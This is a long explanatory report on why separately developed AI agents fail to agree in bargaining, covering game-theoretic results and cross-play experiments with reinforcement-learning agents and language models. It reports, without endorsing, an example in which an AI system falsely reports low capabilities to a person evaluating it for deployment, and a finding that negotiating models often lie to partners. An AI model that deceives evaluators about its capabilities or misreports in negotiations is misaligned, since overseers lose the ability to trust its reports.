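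Clifton calls this the prior selection problem. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* includes the example of the threat mistaken for a bluff. Suppose, for illustration, that the threatener demands 2 units of value and threatens to do 10 units of harm. The target gives in if it thinks the probability that the threatener has committed itself is above 0.2, because the expected harm is then greater than the demand. A threatener that can commit does so only if it expects the target to give in. If it thinks the target's probability is 0.3 when it is actually 0.1, it makes the threat, the target refuses, and the harm follows. A shared prior prevents the harm in this example, because the target gives in if the shared probability is 0.3, and the threatener has no reason to make the threat if it is 0.1. The target can still be extorted, however.

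If the agents averaged the probabilities they reported, the target would gain by understating its own. Clifton suggests that developers could agree beforehand on a measure of how well a probability fits the data both sides have seen. Both agents would then adopt the probability that fits best.

### Beliefs that more data will not correct

A measure of fit helps only if the data favour one belief over another. Clifton describes cases in which they don't in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*. A model is unidentifiable if another model predicts exactly the same observations, because no amount of data can then distinguish them. Models that make nearly the same predictions are also hard to tell apart when data are limited.

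His example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. In experiments, people often refuse low offers. They may dislike unfair treatment, or want a reputation for refusing such offers in case they meet the proposer again.

Clifton gives the responder two parameters, which matter only for offers below 0.4 of the pot. F measures how much the responder dislikes an unfair offer, and I measures how much it expects to gain later by refusing one. The responder accepts a low offer only if the offer exceeds F + I. Under the fairness explanation, F is 0.15 and I is 0.05. Under the reputation explanation, these values are swapped. Both explanations predict that the responder will refuse anything below 0.2, so watching a million games would not change the probabilities a proposer assigns to them.

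The proposer then makes an offer in a game that both sides know they will never repeat. Reputation no longer matters, so the responder accepts anything above F. The proposer can offer slightly more than 0.15 and keep about 0.85 for certain, or offer slightly more than 0.05 and keep about 0.95 if the reputation explanation is right. If it considers the two explanations equally likely, it makes the higher offer. If it gives the reputation explanation a probability of 0.9, the lower offer has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so it makes the lower offer. If the responder actually dislikes unfairness, it refuses that offer and both get nothing.

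The proposer only narrowly favors the gamble, which it takes only if it assigns the wrong explanation a probability above about 0.895, and Clifton acknowledges choosing a prior that would produce a bad outcome. One offer of 0.1 in a game that both sides knew to be a single round would also have shown the proposer which explanation was right. In a dispute with very high stakes, however, agents may have no informative trial before the dispute itself, and a rival's behavior in minor disputes may be a poor guide to its behavior in a major one.

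Clifton gives two reasons to expect more trouble of this kind among strategic agents than in ordinary prediction. An agent has more to model, because its rival's behaviour depends on what the rival believes about others, including what it thinks they believe. Agents also sometimes hide their private information by behaving as a different type would, as when a responder refuses a low offer to look tough. He suggests choosing the initial priors carefully and building agents that can reason about many models that fit the data equally well.

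### Agents that see different games

In the cases so far, the agents have disagreed about probabilities or motives but have recognised the same options and order of moves. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) studies agents that may also disagree about those. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is a graph that links chance events, decisions and payoffs. The paper gives each agent its own diagram, along with beliefs about the other agents' diagrams and beliefs, and drops the assumption of a common prior.

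In the paper's running example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It reports its level to a person, who then decides whether to deploy it. The person can already see the true level and is testing for honesty. The person's payoff is 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for deploying nothing. The system wrongly believes that the person can't see its level, is testing for dangerous capabilities and wants to deploy only a weak system. Its payoff is 1 if it is deployed and −1 otherwise, so it always reports low capabilities.

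When the system's capabilities are high, the person sees its false report and doesn't deploy the system. Both chose sensibly given the games they thought they were playing, but the system gets −1 and the person gets 0. An honest report would have given both a payoff of 1.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such games have Nash equilibria under fairly mild conditions, but they find these equilibria unconvincing. Each agent must choose a best response according to its own beliefs, but those beliefs can include irrational behaviour by others. In the example, the system could be in equilibrium while expecting the person to act at random, even though this would be irrational in the game the system believes they are both playing. They propose a different method for agents that reason through a limited number of levels. At the lowest level, an agent treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed and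 chooses its best reply. The agent one level up takes that reply as given and chooses its own, and so on. This may better predict what mismatched agents will do, but it doesn't give them a way to avoid a bad outcome.

They also quote a textbook's statement that, among all possible combinations of beliefs, the ones that fit a common prior are "a set of measure zero", like a single point on a line. This supports Clifton's view that developers shouldn't expect a common prior to appear by accident, but it doesn't show that agents will usually fail to agree. Beliefs that almost fit a common prior also fall outside the set, and in the prize example, flexible agents can still reach a deal if their joint overconfidence is no more than 0.2.

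### Building a shared model during the negotiation

Developers could try to give their agents the same model in advance, but they can't foresee every situation. Clifton's collaborative game specification is a way for the agents to construct a shared model when they meet. As Clifton describes it, the procedure works as follows:

1. Each agent forms its own model of the game. If the agent has no explicit model, its developer might extract one from its behaviour.
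2. Each agent reports a model to the other, which may differ from the one it believes.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's report. If either rejects, both do what they would have done without the procedure.
4. If both accept, they combine the reports, for example by averaging them.
5. They apply a selection rule to the combined model and act on the result.

In the prize example, A reports that its chance of winning is 0.7, and B reports that A's chance is 0.4. The average is 0.55, and Nash's rule gives A 5.5 and B 4.5. But if both agents still believed their original estimates, they would rather fight, since A would expect 6 from a fight and B would expect 5. The procedure therefore suits agents that treat their models as noisy estimates and learn from each other's reports. It could also work if developers committed their agents to it before anyone knew the estimates.

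Clifton simulates the problem from the developers' point of view. The agents play a version of Chicken in which each sees the payoffs with its own random error. In two of the possible outcomes, one agent yields and the other goes ahead, and the error determines which of these two appears to have the higher total payoff. By default, each agent plays its part in the one that looks better to it. Each goes ahead half the time, so they collide in a quarter of cases and both yield in another quarter.

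Under the procedure, each agent can distort one number in its report: Agent 1's payoff when Agent 1 goes ahead and Agent 2 yields. The agents average their reports and play the outcome with the higher total payoff, unless the reports differ by 8σ or more, where σ is the size of the noise. Clifton set σ to 0.5, allowed distortions of 0, σ/3, 2σ/3 or σ in each agent's favour, and ran 1,000 replicates. He then treated the choice of distortion as a game between the two developers and found a single equilibrium.

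Combining the models helps by design. Agents that work from the same averaged payoffs pick the same outcome, so they don't collide, and equal distortions in opposite directions cancel out. The simulation is a much weaker test of whether the threat of rejection keeps agents honest. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two honest reports would differ by 8σ, the cutoff for rejection, less than once in ten million tries. Even if both agents exaggerated as much as the simulation allowed, they would reach the cutoff less than once in 50,000 tries. Clifton says he found the cutoff "by fiddling around" and that real training would optimise it.

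### Why honesty requires some refusals

Agents have good reason to exaggerate when nobody can check their reports. In the prize example, each time B lowers its report of A's chance by 0.1, the average falls by 0.05 and B's share rises by 0.5. A gains in the same way by raising its report. If both accept every report, A reports 1 and B reports 0. The average is then 0.5 regardless of what either agent knows, so the reports carry no information.

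Each agent can deter exaggeration by rejecting reports that are too far from its own model, since a large difference is evidence of lying. An agent that exaggerates then risks losing the deal. But honest agents can also have very different models, and making an exception for every rival that seemed sincere would encourage exaggeration again. According to Clifton, agents in equilibrium therefore sometimes fail to agree on a common model in the simple version of the procedure. Agents could accept larger differences if they could check how the other side had arrived at its model.

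Clifton would have developers add this behaviour to their ordinary training. Alongside the strategies they already planned to consider, they would include some that can report a model, judge the other side's report, combine the two and apply an acceptable selection rule. An agent that learns by imitation could watch people go through these steps. People would find it hard to write down a model of a complicated dispute, so Clifton suggests extracting models from trained systems. They would find it even harder to choose a report that left them better off than not taking part, so Clifton suggests trying out reporting strategies in a realistic simulator.

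He also lists ways the procedure could make things worse. The agents might agree on a model in which conflict is part of the equilibrium. This can happen for the reasons Fearon gives for war, or because a side carries out a threat to show resolve or punishes a betrayal that never happened. The shared model could also be wrong. If both sides underestimate how often warning systems falsely report missile launches, they may agree to keep nuclear weapons on a sensitive trigger, believing they will almost certainly never use them.

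The training could also change how the agents behave outside negotiations. An agent that has learned to specify a model of the world, assign values to outcomes and maximise the expected value may start to do so elsewhere, which many AI safety researchers consider dangerous. Clifton therefore wants any version of the procedure to preserve the safety properties that a system already has. For example, it shouldn't make a system that considers only short-term results start planning for the long term.

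Even with this procedure, developers must still coordinate on how their agents report, when they refuse and which selection rule they apply. These choices form another game with many equilibria. Clifton's formal version also assumes that both developers train their agents on the same distribution of situations, and that the agents face that same distribution once deployed. He calls the second assumption "extremely unrealistic".

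### What a shared prior cannot do

Even if developers agree on one prior, their agents may still fight. In the earlier version where B is privately strong or weak with equal probability, suppose A makes a single final offer. A strong B expects 5 from a fight and a weak B expects 2. If A offers 5, both types accept and A keeps 5. If A offers 2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 8, while a strong B fights and A expects 3. Offering 2 gives A 5.5 on average, so A makes the low offer and the agents fight half the time, even though they share a prior and neither has made a mistake.

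A better bargaining procedure would prevent this fight. If the agents had to accept or reject an even split, both types of B would accept 5, and so would A, which expects only 4.5 on average from a fight. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) works out whether some procedure can always keep the peace between two countries in a dispute. In its model, a country's payoff from war is its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting, the countries have a common prior, and each can reject any settlement and fight.

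A theorem called the revelation principle makes it possible to make claims about every possible negotiation procedure. Any equilibrium outcome of a negotiation, however complicated, is also an equilibrium outcome of a simple scheme in which each side reports its type and has no reason to lie. So if no such scheme always avoids war, no negotiation does.

Fey and Ramsay find that whether a procedure can always avoid war depends on what the countries are uncertain about. If the countries know the odds of winning but not each other's costs, some procedures always avoid war. In the prize example, if both agents know that A's chance of winning is 0.55, they can divide the prize in proportion to the odds, with 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. Neither could expect more than this from a fight, however small its costs. This division doesn't depend on either side's private costs, and Fey and Ramsay prove that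 payoffs under any procedure that always avoids war must be insensitive to private information in the same way.

If the countries are uncertain about each other's strength and war would do little enough damage, every procedure with voluntary agreements leaves some chance of war. The prize example is a simpler case, in which only B's strength is unknown. B's strength affects its payoff only if there is a fight, so if a strong B got better terms in a settlement, a weak B would claim to be strong. B must therefore get the same share on average whether it is strong or weak, and that share must be at least 5 to satisfy a strong B. If B is strong with probability 0.2, A expects 5.4 from a fight, so the two sides together need at least 10.4, but the prize is only 10. No procedure can guarantee peace unless somebody else supplies the missing 0.4. Fey and Ramsay find that subsidies from a third country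 or an international organisation can settle such conflicts peacefully.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar limit on trade in 1983. If a buyer and a seller each have private information about what an item is worth to them, and it isn't certain which of them values it more, no voluntary procedure without outside money can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values it more. The buyer gains by understating its value and the seller by overstating it, and the payments needed to get both to report their values truthfully would exceed the gains from trade. A buyer and seller may not know whether a worthwhile deal exists. Fey and Ramsay point out that countries on the brink of war always know that one does, because war does damage that a settlement would avoid, but even this knowledge isn't enough to guarantee a settlement.

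### Disclosing information on conditions

In these examples, weak agents cause trouble by posing as strong ones. If B could prove its strength, the agents could use Nash's rule to settle for 4 and 6 when B was strong and for 7 and 3 when it was weak, and neither would gain from a fight. Often the option to disclose is enough, because of what economists call unravelling. Strong agents prove their strength, so others take silence as a sign of weakness, and soon nobody gains by hiding anything.

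Disclosure can fail when proof of strength also reveals information that a rival could exploit. In an example from *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), a country can let inspectors verify how strong its army is, but they will also discover which of two places is its weak point. Its rival would gain from a sneak attack on the weak point but would lose more by attacking the other place, so it won't attack without knowing which is which. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer too low for the strong country to accept, and the two go to war.

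DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that determines what the side reveals and how it acts, depending on the other side's device. The strong country's device opens its army to inspection only if the rival's device commits the rival to the agreed settlement and so rules out a sneak attack. If the rival submits any other device, the strong country reveals nothing and acts to minimise the rival's payoff.

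They prove that such devices can support any achievable set of payoffs in which each type of each player expects at least as much as it could get when the others punish it. The punishing players may share their information with one another, but they hide it from the player they punish. An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, for devices that couldn't disclose information, also required that no player gain by lying about its type. Conditional disclosure removes this requirement, which rules out full efficiency in settings like Myerson and Satterthwaite's. The agents can then reach efficient agreements without a mediator, although they still need a random signal they can all see.

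The theorem assumes that agents can read one another's devices, make commitments they can't break, and prove that what they disclose is true. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have these abilities to the necessary degree, and they present the result as an ideal for research to aim at. Fey and Ramsay's limit still applies to agents that can't prove their strength and can back out of any deal.

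The theorem also starts from a common prior, so it doesn't solve the prior selection problem. Disclosure removes disagreements that come from private information, but A and B could inspect everything the other side has and still disagree about who would win, because they extrapolate differently from the same facts. The agents also have to select one agreement, since the devices can support many. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention the need to coordinate on a target or to be flexible about it.

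An agent can show its commitments by letting other agents read its device's code, but that code may also expose information the agent wants to protect. One possible solution is to store the commitments and the private information separately. Another is for the agents to place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other's full code and report only what the devices have agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

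Neither arrangement helps if the agents can't understand what they are reading. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in millions of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could interpret each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated on how to make them legible.

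## Experiments with agents built separately

People also bring different standards of fairness to a bargain. *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues, reports the best-known measurements, taken from ultimatum games played by foragers, herders and farmers in fifteen small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the pot among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused a low offer, while some responders among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half.

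These results don't show what would happen if a Machiguenga proposer met a responder from Papua New Guinea, because participants played with members of their own society. People might offer more to a foreigner than to a neighbour, or accept less. Stastny and colleagues, who cite an earlier report of the same research, note that researchers have paid much less attention to whether agents with different norms can overcome their disagreement. This is easier to test with artificial agents, since an experimenter can train them separately and then make them play each other.

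### Four games and two kinds of learner

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested separately trained agents that used reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The researchers compared self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, to cross-play, in which agents meet partners from other training runs.

Two of the four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas, which have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for any coin it takes but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour, so the players do best if each leaves the other's coins alone.

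The other two games were asymmetric bargaining problems: a repeated version of the contract game and a variant of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at a time. In the Coin Game variant, the players can collect a Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. A fairer arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a Disagreement coin without being punished.

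One of the learning methods, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), takes into account that the partner is learning too. Write θ₁ for the adjustable parameters of Agent 1, V₁ and V₂ for the two agents' expected payoffs, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the rates at which a payoff changes with each agent's parameters. At each step, Agent 1 changes θ₁ by

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ and η set the step sizes. The first term is ordinary learning. The second estimates how a change in Agent 1's behaviour would alter Agent 2's next learning step, and how that would affect Agent 1's payoff.

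The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts from an explicit welfare function. An agent learns a cooperative strategy that maximises this function, along with a punishment strategy for when its partner stops cooperating. Some agents maximised the sum of payoffs, while others used an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the two players' running rewards.

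Stastny and colleagues needed a measure of success that didn't favour either function. For each welfare function w in use, they calculated

(w(outcome) − w(failure)) / (w(best possible outcome) − w(failure))

and took the highest result as the normalised score. In the contract game, always signing Draft B scores 1 because it maximises the sum, and always signing Draft S scores 1 if it is best under the inequity-averse function. Permanent mismatch scores 0. A low score therefore means that the outcome was poor by every standard the agents used.

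### Cooperation between strangers

In the social dilemmas, agents usually still cooperated with partners from other training runs. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that had the same welfare function, and much worse with partners that had a different one.

LOLA agents have no built-in welfare function, yet some pairs learned to sign one draft in the contract game and some the other. When agents from different pairs then played each other, they failed to sign the same draft. This supports Torges's suggestion that accidents of training can create incompatibilities that no developer chose.

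A table in the appendix gives scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric coin game. The flexible agents in this table can switch between the two welfare functions.

| | Agent 2 utilitarian | Agent 2 inequity-averse | Agent 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Agent 1 inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Agent 1 flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

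A utilitarian Agent 1 and an inequity-averse Agent 2 score 0.12, but they score 0.92 if they swap rules. A likely explanation is that Agent 1 gains more from Cooperation coins, so when it is utilitarian, it treats its partner's taking of Disagreement coins as defection and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing behaviour that was meant to be fair. An inequity-averse Agent 1 would tolerate its partner taking Disagreement coins, but a utilitarian partner doesn't take them, so no conflict arises. Different rules therefore cause conflict only when one agent claims something that the other's rule forbids.

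The experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often. The agents were small networks that knew each other's rewards exactly, so they could disagree only about the rule. The experimenters chose the training settings that worked best in self-play. They also discarded runs in which agents trained to maximise the sum had learned the egalitarian outcome instead, which made the disagreement clearer. In the asymmetric coin game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents. Even the runs labelled utilitarian differed so little from the rest that pairing the two groups caused little additional failure.

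### Agents that can change their rule

An agent that follows a single rule has no good response to a partner that follows another. Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which choose among several norms based on what has happened so far. They define a norm as a specification of how to behave, how to detect departures from that behaviour, and how to punish them.

Their version of tit-for-tat gives the agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function and draws again from the set if its partner seems to be following a different one. If the partner is simply defecting, the agent punishes it. In the contract game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

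Suppose that both agents can follow either rule, choose between them with equal probability, and notice a mismatch after one round. Each attempt has a 50% chance of a match, so they lose one round on average before settling on a draft. If Agent 1 instead chooses Draft B 90% of the time while Agent 2 still chooses evenly, they still lose one round on average, but they settle on Draft B nine times out of ten. This gives each developer a reason to make its agent favour the developer's own draft. But if both agents do so 90% of the time, they match in only 18% of attempts and lose four or five rounds on average.

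Flexibility also helped in the asymmetric coin game. Against an inequity-averse Agent 2, making a utilitarian Agent 1 flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91. Making Agent 2 flexible instead raised it only to 0.69. An inequity-averse Agent 1, which already did well with every partner, scored slightly lower after becoming flexible.

An agent can't become fully robust to other rules without becoming exploitable. Suppose Agent 1 comes from a pair that always signs Draft B, Agent 2 comes from a pair that always signs Draft S, and each pair was in equilibrium. Agent 2's original partner earned 2 per round and had no better strategy against Agent 2, so Agent 1 can't earn more than 2 either. Likewise, Agent 2 can't earn more than 1 against Agent 1. At best, Agent 1 earns 2 per round and Agent 2 earns 1, the same as if they signed B in a third of rounds, signed S in another third, and mismatched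 in the rest.

If Agent 1 let an S-signing partner earn more than 1, its original partner could gain by acting like the S-signing one, and the agreement on Draft B would no longer be an equilibrium. Stastny and colleagues note that this limit applies even if the agents can communicate. Without special care, the agents can do far worse than (2, 1), because each may treat the other's first departure as a betrayal and punish it permanently.

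### Language models in the contract game

Most of today's agents are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and then receive further training that differs between companies. A match between two developers' models is therefore cross-play between agents trained on much of the same text.

Early results in games like the contract game were poor. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), Akata and colleagues found that language models could cooperate in repeated games but did badly in coordination games such as Battle of the Sexes, the older name for Bach or Stravinsky. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy in which the model predicts its partner's move before choosing its own. The models could often predict a partner's move but didn't act on the prediction.

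*FAIRGAME* (2025) tested repeated versions of the game and found that coordination improved over time for every model. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, but Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to match. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), agents coordinated less well when they could exchange messages, although that experiment used a reduced number of runs and its results varied widely with the model and the language of play.

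Even copies of the same model can fail to coordinate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested models that knew they were playing copies of themselves but couldn't communicate with them. In most types of two-player game, the copies did better than the Nash equilibrium used as a baseline. In the Battle of the Sexes, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worse. One possible reason is that the two copies reason the same way in different roles, so each decides to hold out for its own favourite outcome.

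When any match suits both players, a shared origin helps more. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), models had to coordinate without communicating, by picking options that stand out. They matched more often when they came from the same family, such as successive versions of Llama or Qwen. This suggests some of the compatibility between models comes from a common developer rather than from human writing in general.

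### Negotiations between developers' models

Models do much better when they can exchange offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. All 1,440 negotiations between models from different developers ended in agreement, but the models divided the surplus unequally. Gemini-3-Pro got 66.7% of it as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max got 27.3% as a seller.

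No one could have predicted these divisions from self-play, where Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus almost evenly. It opened with aggressive offers, which cancelled out when both sides made them but won it a larger share against partners that made softer counteroffers. This resembles the exploitability problem in Stastny and colleagues' experiments. The models avoided deadlock by conceding, and the one that conceded more earned less.

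Other pairings show smaller differences. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 as a seller against itself and 0.513 against the other buyer. The second frontier seller, Terra, scored 0.503 and 0.504.

Deals are less certain in more complicated negotiations. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) paired thirteen models with one another on cases from a business-school course. Depending on the model, 78.9% to 96.5% of negotiations ended in a deal. The rate for an arbitrary pair of models is probably lower, because the researchers first removed models that couldn't reliably close a deal with a copy of themselves. A missing deal doesn't necessarily mean that the two sides disagreed about fairness, because the researchers also counted a negotiation as failed if they couldn't verify the agreement from the models' final output. Claude Opus 4.5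 produced valid output only 68.3% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also found that models often lied, from about 11% of the time for Grok-4 to 40% for Gemini-3-Pro. Agents that lied more than their partners tended to get a larger share. This is a problem for Clifton's collaborative game specification, which relies on agents' reports.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) compares self-play and cross-play directly. In its game, two agents need materials from a common pool for private projects. They exchange up to five messages each and then place orders simultaneously. If their combined orders exceed the supply, both get nothing. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each. The table gives the reward each pair earned as a percentage of the highest possible joint reward.

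| | Strong conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68.2 | 94.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 56.8 | 76.1 |
| Sonnet with GPT-5 mini | 79.8 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen | 74.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen with Sonnet | 63.8 | 85.1 |

Under strong conflict, every mixed pair did at least as well as either of its models paired with itself. The Sonnet and GPT-5 mini pair over-ordered in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% and 22.7% when each model was paired with itself. The mixed pair didn't find the best joint plan more often than two GPT-5 mini agents did, so its advantage came mainly from avoiding collisions. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour may help when goals conflict.

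This is the opposite of what Stastny and colleagues found, but the game left less room for normative disagreement. The researchers generated scenarios in which both agents could earn the same amount alone and the best joint plan could favour either of them. The game is therefore closer to the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which the usual selection rules don't conflict. The agents also needed to talk, because neither knew the other's projects. Under strong conflict, pairs of identical models earned 63.2% of the possible joint reward with messages and 18.0% without.

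Language models also did relatively well with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must interpret each other's hints. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), mixed teams of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between the two models' self-play scores. Traditional reinforcement-learning agents do significantly worse with partners they haven't trained with. But Hanabi players share one score and never have to decide who gets more, so the result is little evidence of how well agents would bargain.

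### People and models

Comparisons with people often have the same weakness as the research in small-scale societies. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each player privately assigned values for most colours. They replayed the same games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and agents programmed to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

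In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible gain and language models up to 62%. People proposed trades that looked fairer but that others rejected more often, while the language models made generous offers that other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents proposed self-interested trades that other Bayesian agents often refused, but they still achieved the highest gains, up to 80%. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so their results don't show how a generous model would do against a person or a Bayesian agent.

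Zhu and colleagues had business students sell a property to GPT-5, which got 60.3% of the surplus across 68 completed deals. In a job negotiation with seven issues, students got 53.8% across 40 deals, which wasn't significantly more than GPT-5 got. Students trained to negotiate and a model trained largely on human text reached agreement in more than 92% of the sessions in each exercise, although neither side had to defend a fixed principle of fairness.

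### When the experimenters supply the procedure

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested which arrangements help models cooperate. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, mostly in four social dilemmas, and the researchers tried every match-up. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

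| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 |
| New partners, with the partner's own record visible | 0.321 |
| New partners, with former partners' records also visible | 0.227 |
| A mediator to which agents can delegate their move | 0.695 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 0.801 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. The large differences show that models don't always reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that reputation may have worked poorly partly because the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting one another's records.

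The experimenters gave the agents a common procedure for choosing contracts and mediators, which is part of what a bargaining standard would provide. Each agent proposed a contract or mediator, all of them voted, and a random draw broke ties. The contracts didn't divide the gains evenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

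The paper also reports a simulation in which more successful models become more common. The average score fell to 0.021 without repetition, mediation or contracts, but rose above 0.99 with any one of them. Competitive pressure can thus encourage cooperation when everyone can tell which actions are cooperative, but these social dilemmas don't test what happens when there are several cooperative outcomes to choose from.

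### Which rule a model follows

If all models followed the same fairness rule, developers would already have part of a standard. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested whether they do by asking models to divide goods between other people. In one example, the first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving the third good to the first person and the first good to the second gives each person a value of 35, but discards the second good. The worse-off person does best if the first person gets only the first good and the second person gets the other two, for values of 45 and 65. The total is highest if the first person gets the first and third goods and the second person gets the second, for values of 80 and 40. Nash's rule would also choose this last allocation if lotteries weren't allowed.

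The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems from an earlier study of human subjects, asking each model each question 100 times. People often minimised inequality, but the models rarely did. They more often chose envy-free divisions, in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. When the researchers offered a menu of divisions instead, GPT-4o and Claude consistently chose the most equal one. The same model can therefore appear to follow different rules depending on whether it proposes a division or picks one from a menu.

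Even when told to care about a particular kind of fairness, models didn't satisfy it consistently, and their answers changed when they were among the recipients themselves. These were 2024 models acting as neutral planners with nothing to gain, but the results suggest that a developer can't make a model reliably follow a selection rule just by naming it in a prompt.

Models may not apply any rule to the payoffs when they negotiate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what their partners wanted. The agents understood it but didn't reliably use it to get better deals, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued each issue. Every rule developed by bargaining theorists would make the agreement depend on those values.

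Models behave more consistently in simple division games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the pot, close to the human average of 40% across 37 studies. OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the Nash demand game, both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than the pot. Models playing each other asked for 32% to 51% on average, so even the two most demanding models would exceed the pot only slightly, while two models that each asked for 32% would leave more than a third of it unclaimed.

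### Compatible by default?

Some evidence suggests that shared training data makes models compatible. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites work by Bhattacharya and colleagues that traces fairness in language-model bargaining to pretraining, the stage at which models learn from general text. Human writing contains many examples of haggling, compromise and equal division. Models that have learned from them could plausibly settle most everyday negotiations without an agreement between their developers, and the high deal rates in cross-play are consistent with this.

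That compatibility seems to depend on the agents being able to talk, at least one side being willing to concede, and an even split being an obvious solution. The contract game has no equally obvious solution. Models also have trouble with simpler versions of the game, even when they play copies of themselves.

Training after pretraining can also make models behave differently from one another. Affonso found that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Two models that work well together may therefore stop doing so after an update. Users also add variation. Qian and colleagues describe a study by Imas and colleagues in which results varied more when people wrote instructions for agents to negotiate on their behalf than when they negotiated directly.

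Agents may also be poor judges of their own compatibility. In related experiments that Tewolde describes, models cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them, and it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or was random. The models tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models.

None of these studies gives models from different developers conflicting fairness rules in an asymmetric bargaining problem and counts the deals they fail to reach. Such a test would need some agents that can't or won't concede, since concessions can hide disagreement about the rule. Disagreement about the situation itself is also untested. An experiment could give two models the same evidence about a dispute, have each estimate its chance of winning, and check whether their estimates leave room for a settlement.

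Developers may also train away some of their agents' willingness to concede. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, reinforcement learning made a 2.3-billion-parameter seller tougher. Its average payoff from completed deals rose from 0.469 to 0.496, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 93.9% to 90.9%, so its overall score barely changed.

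## What can be secured without a common selection rule

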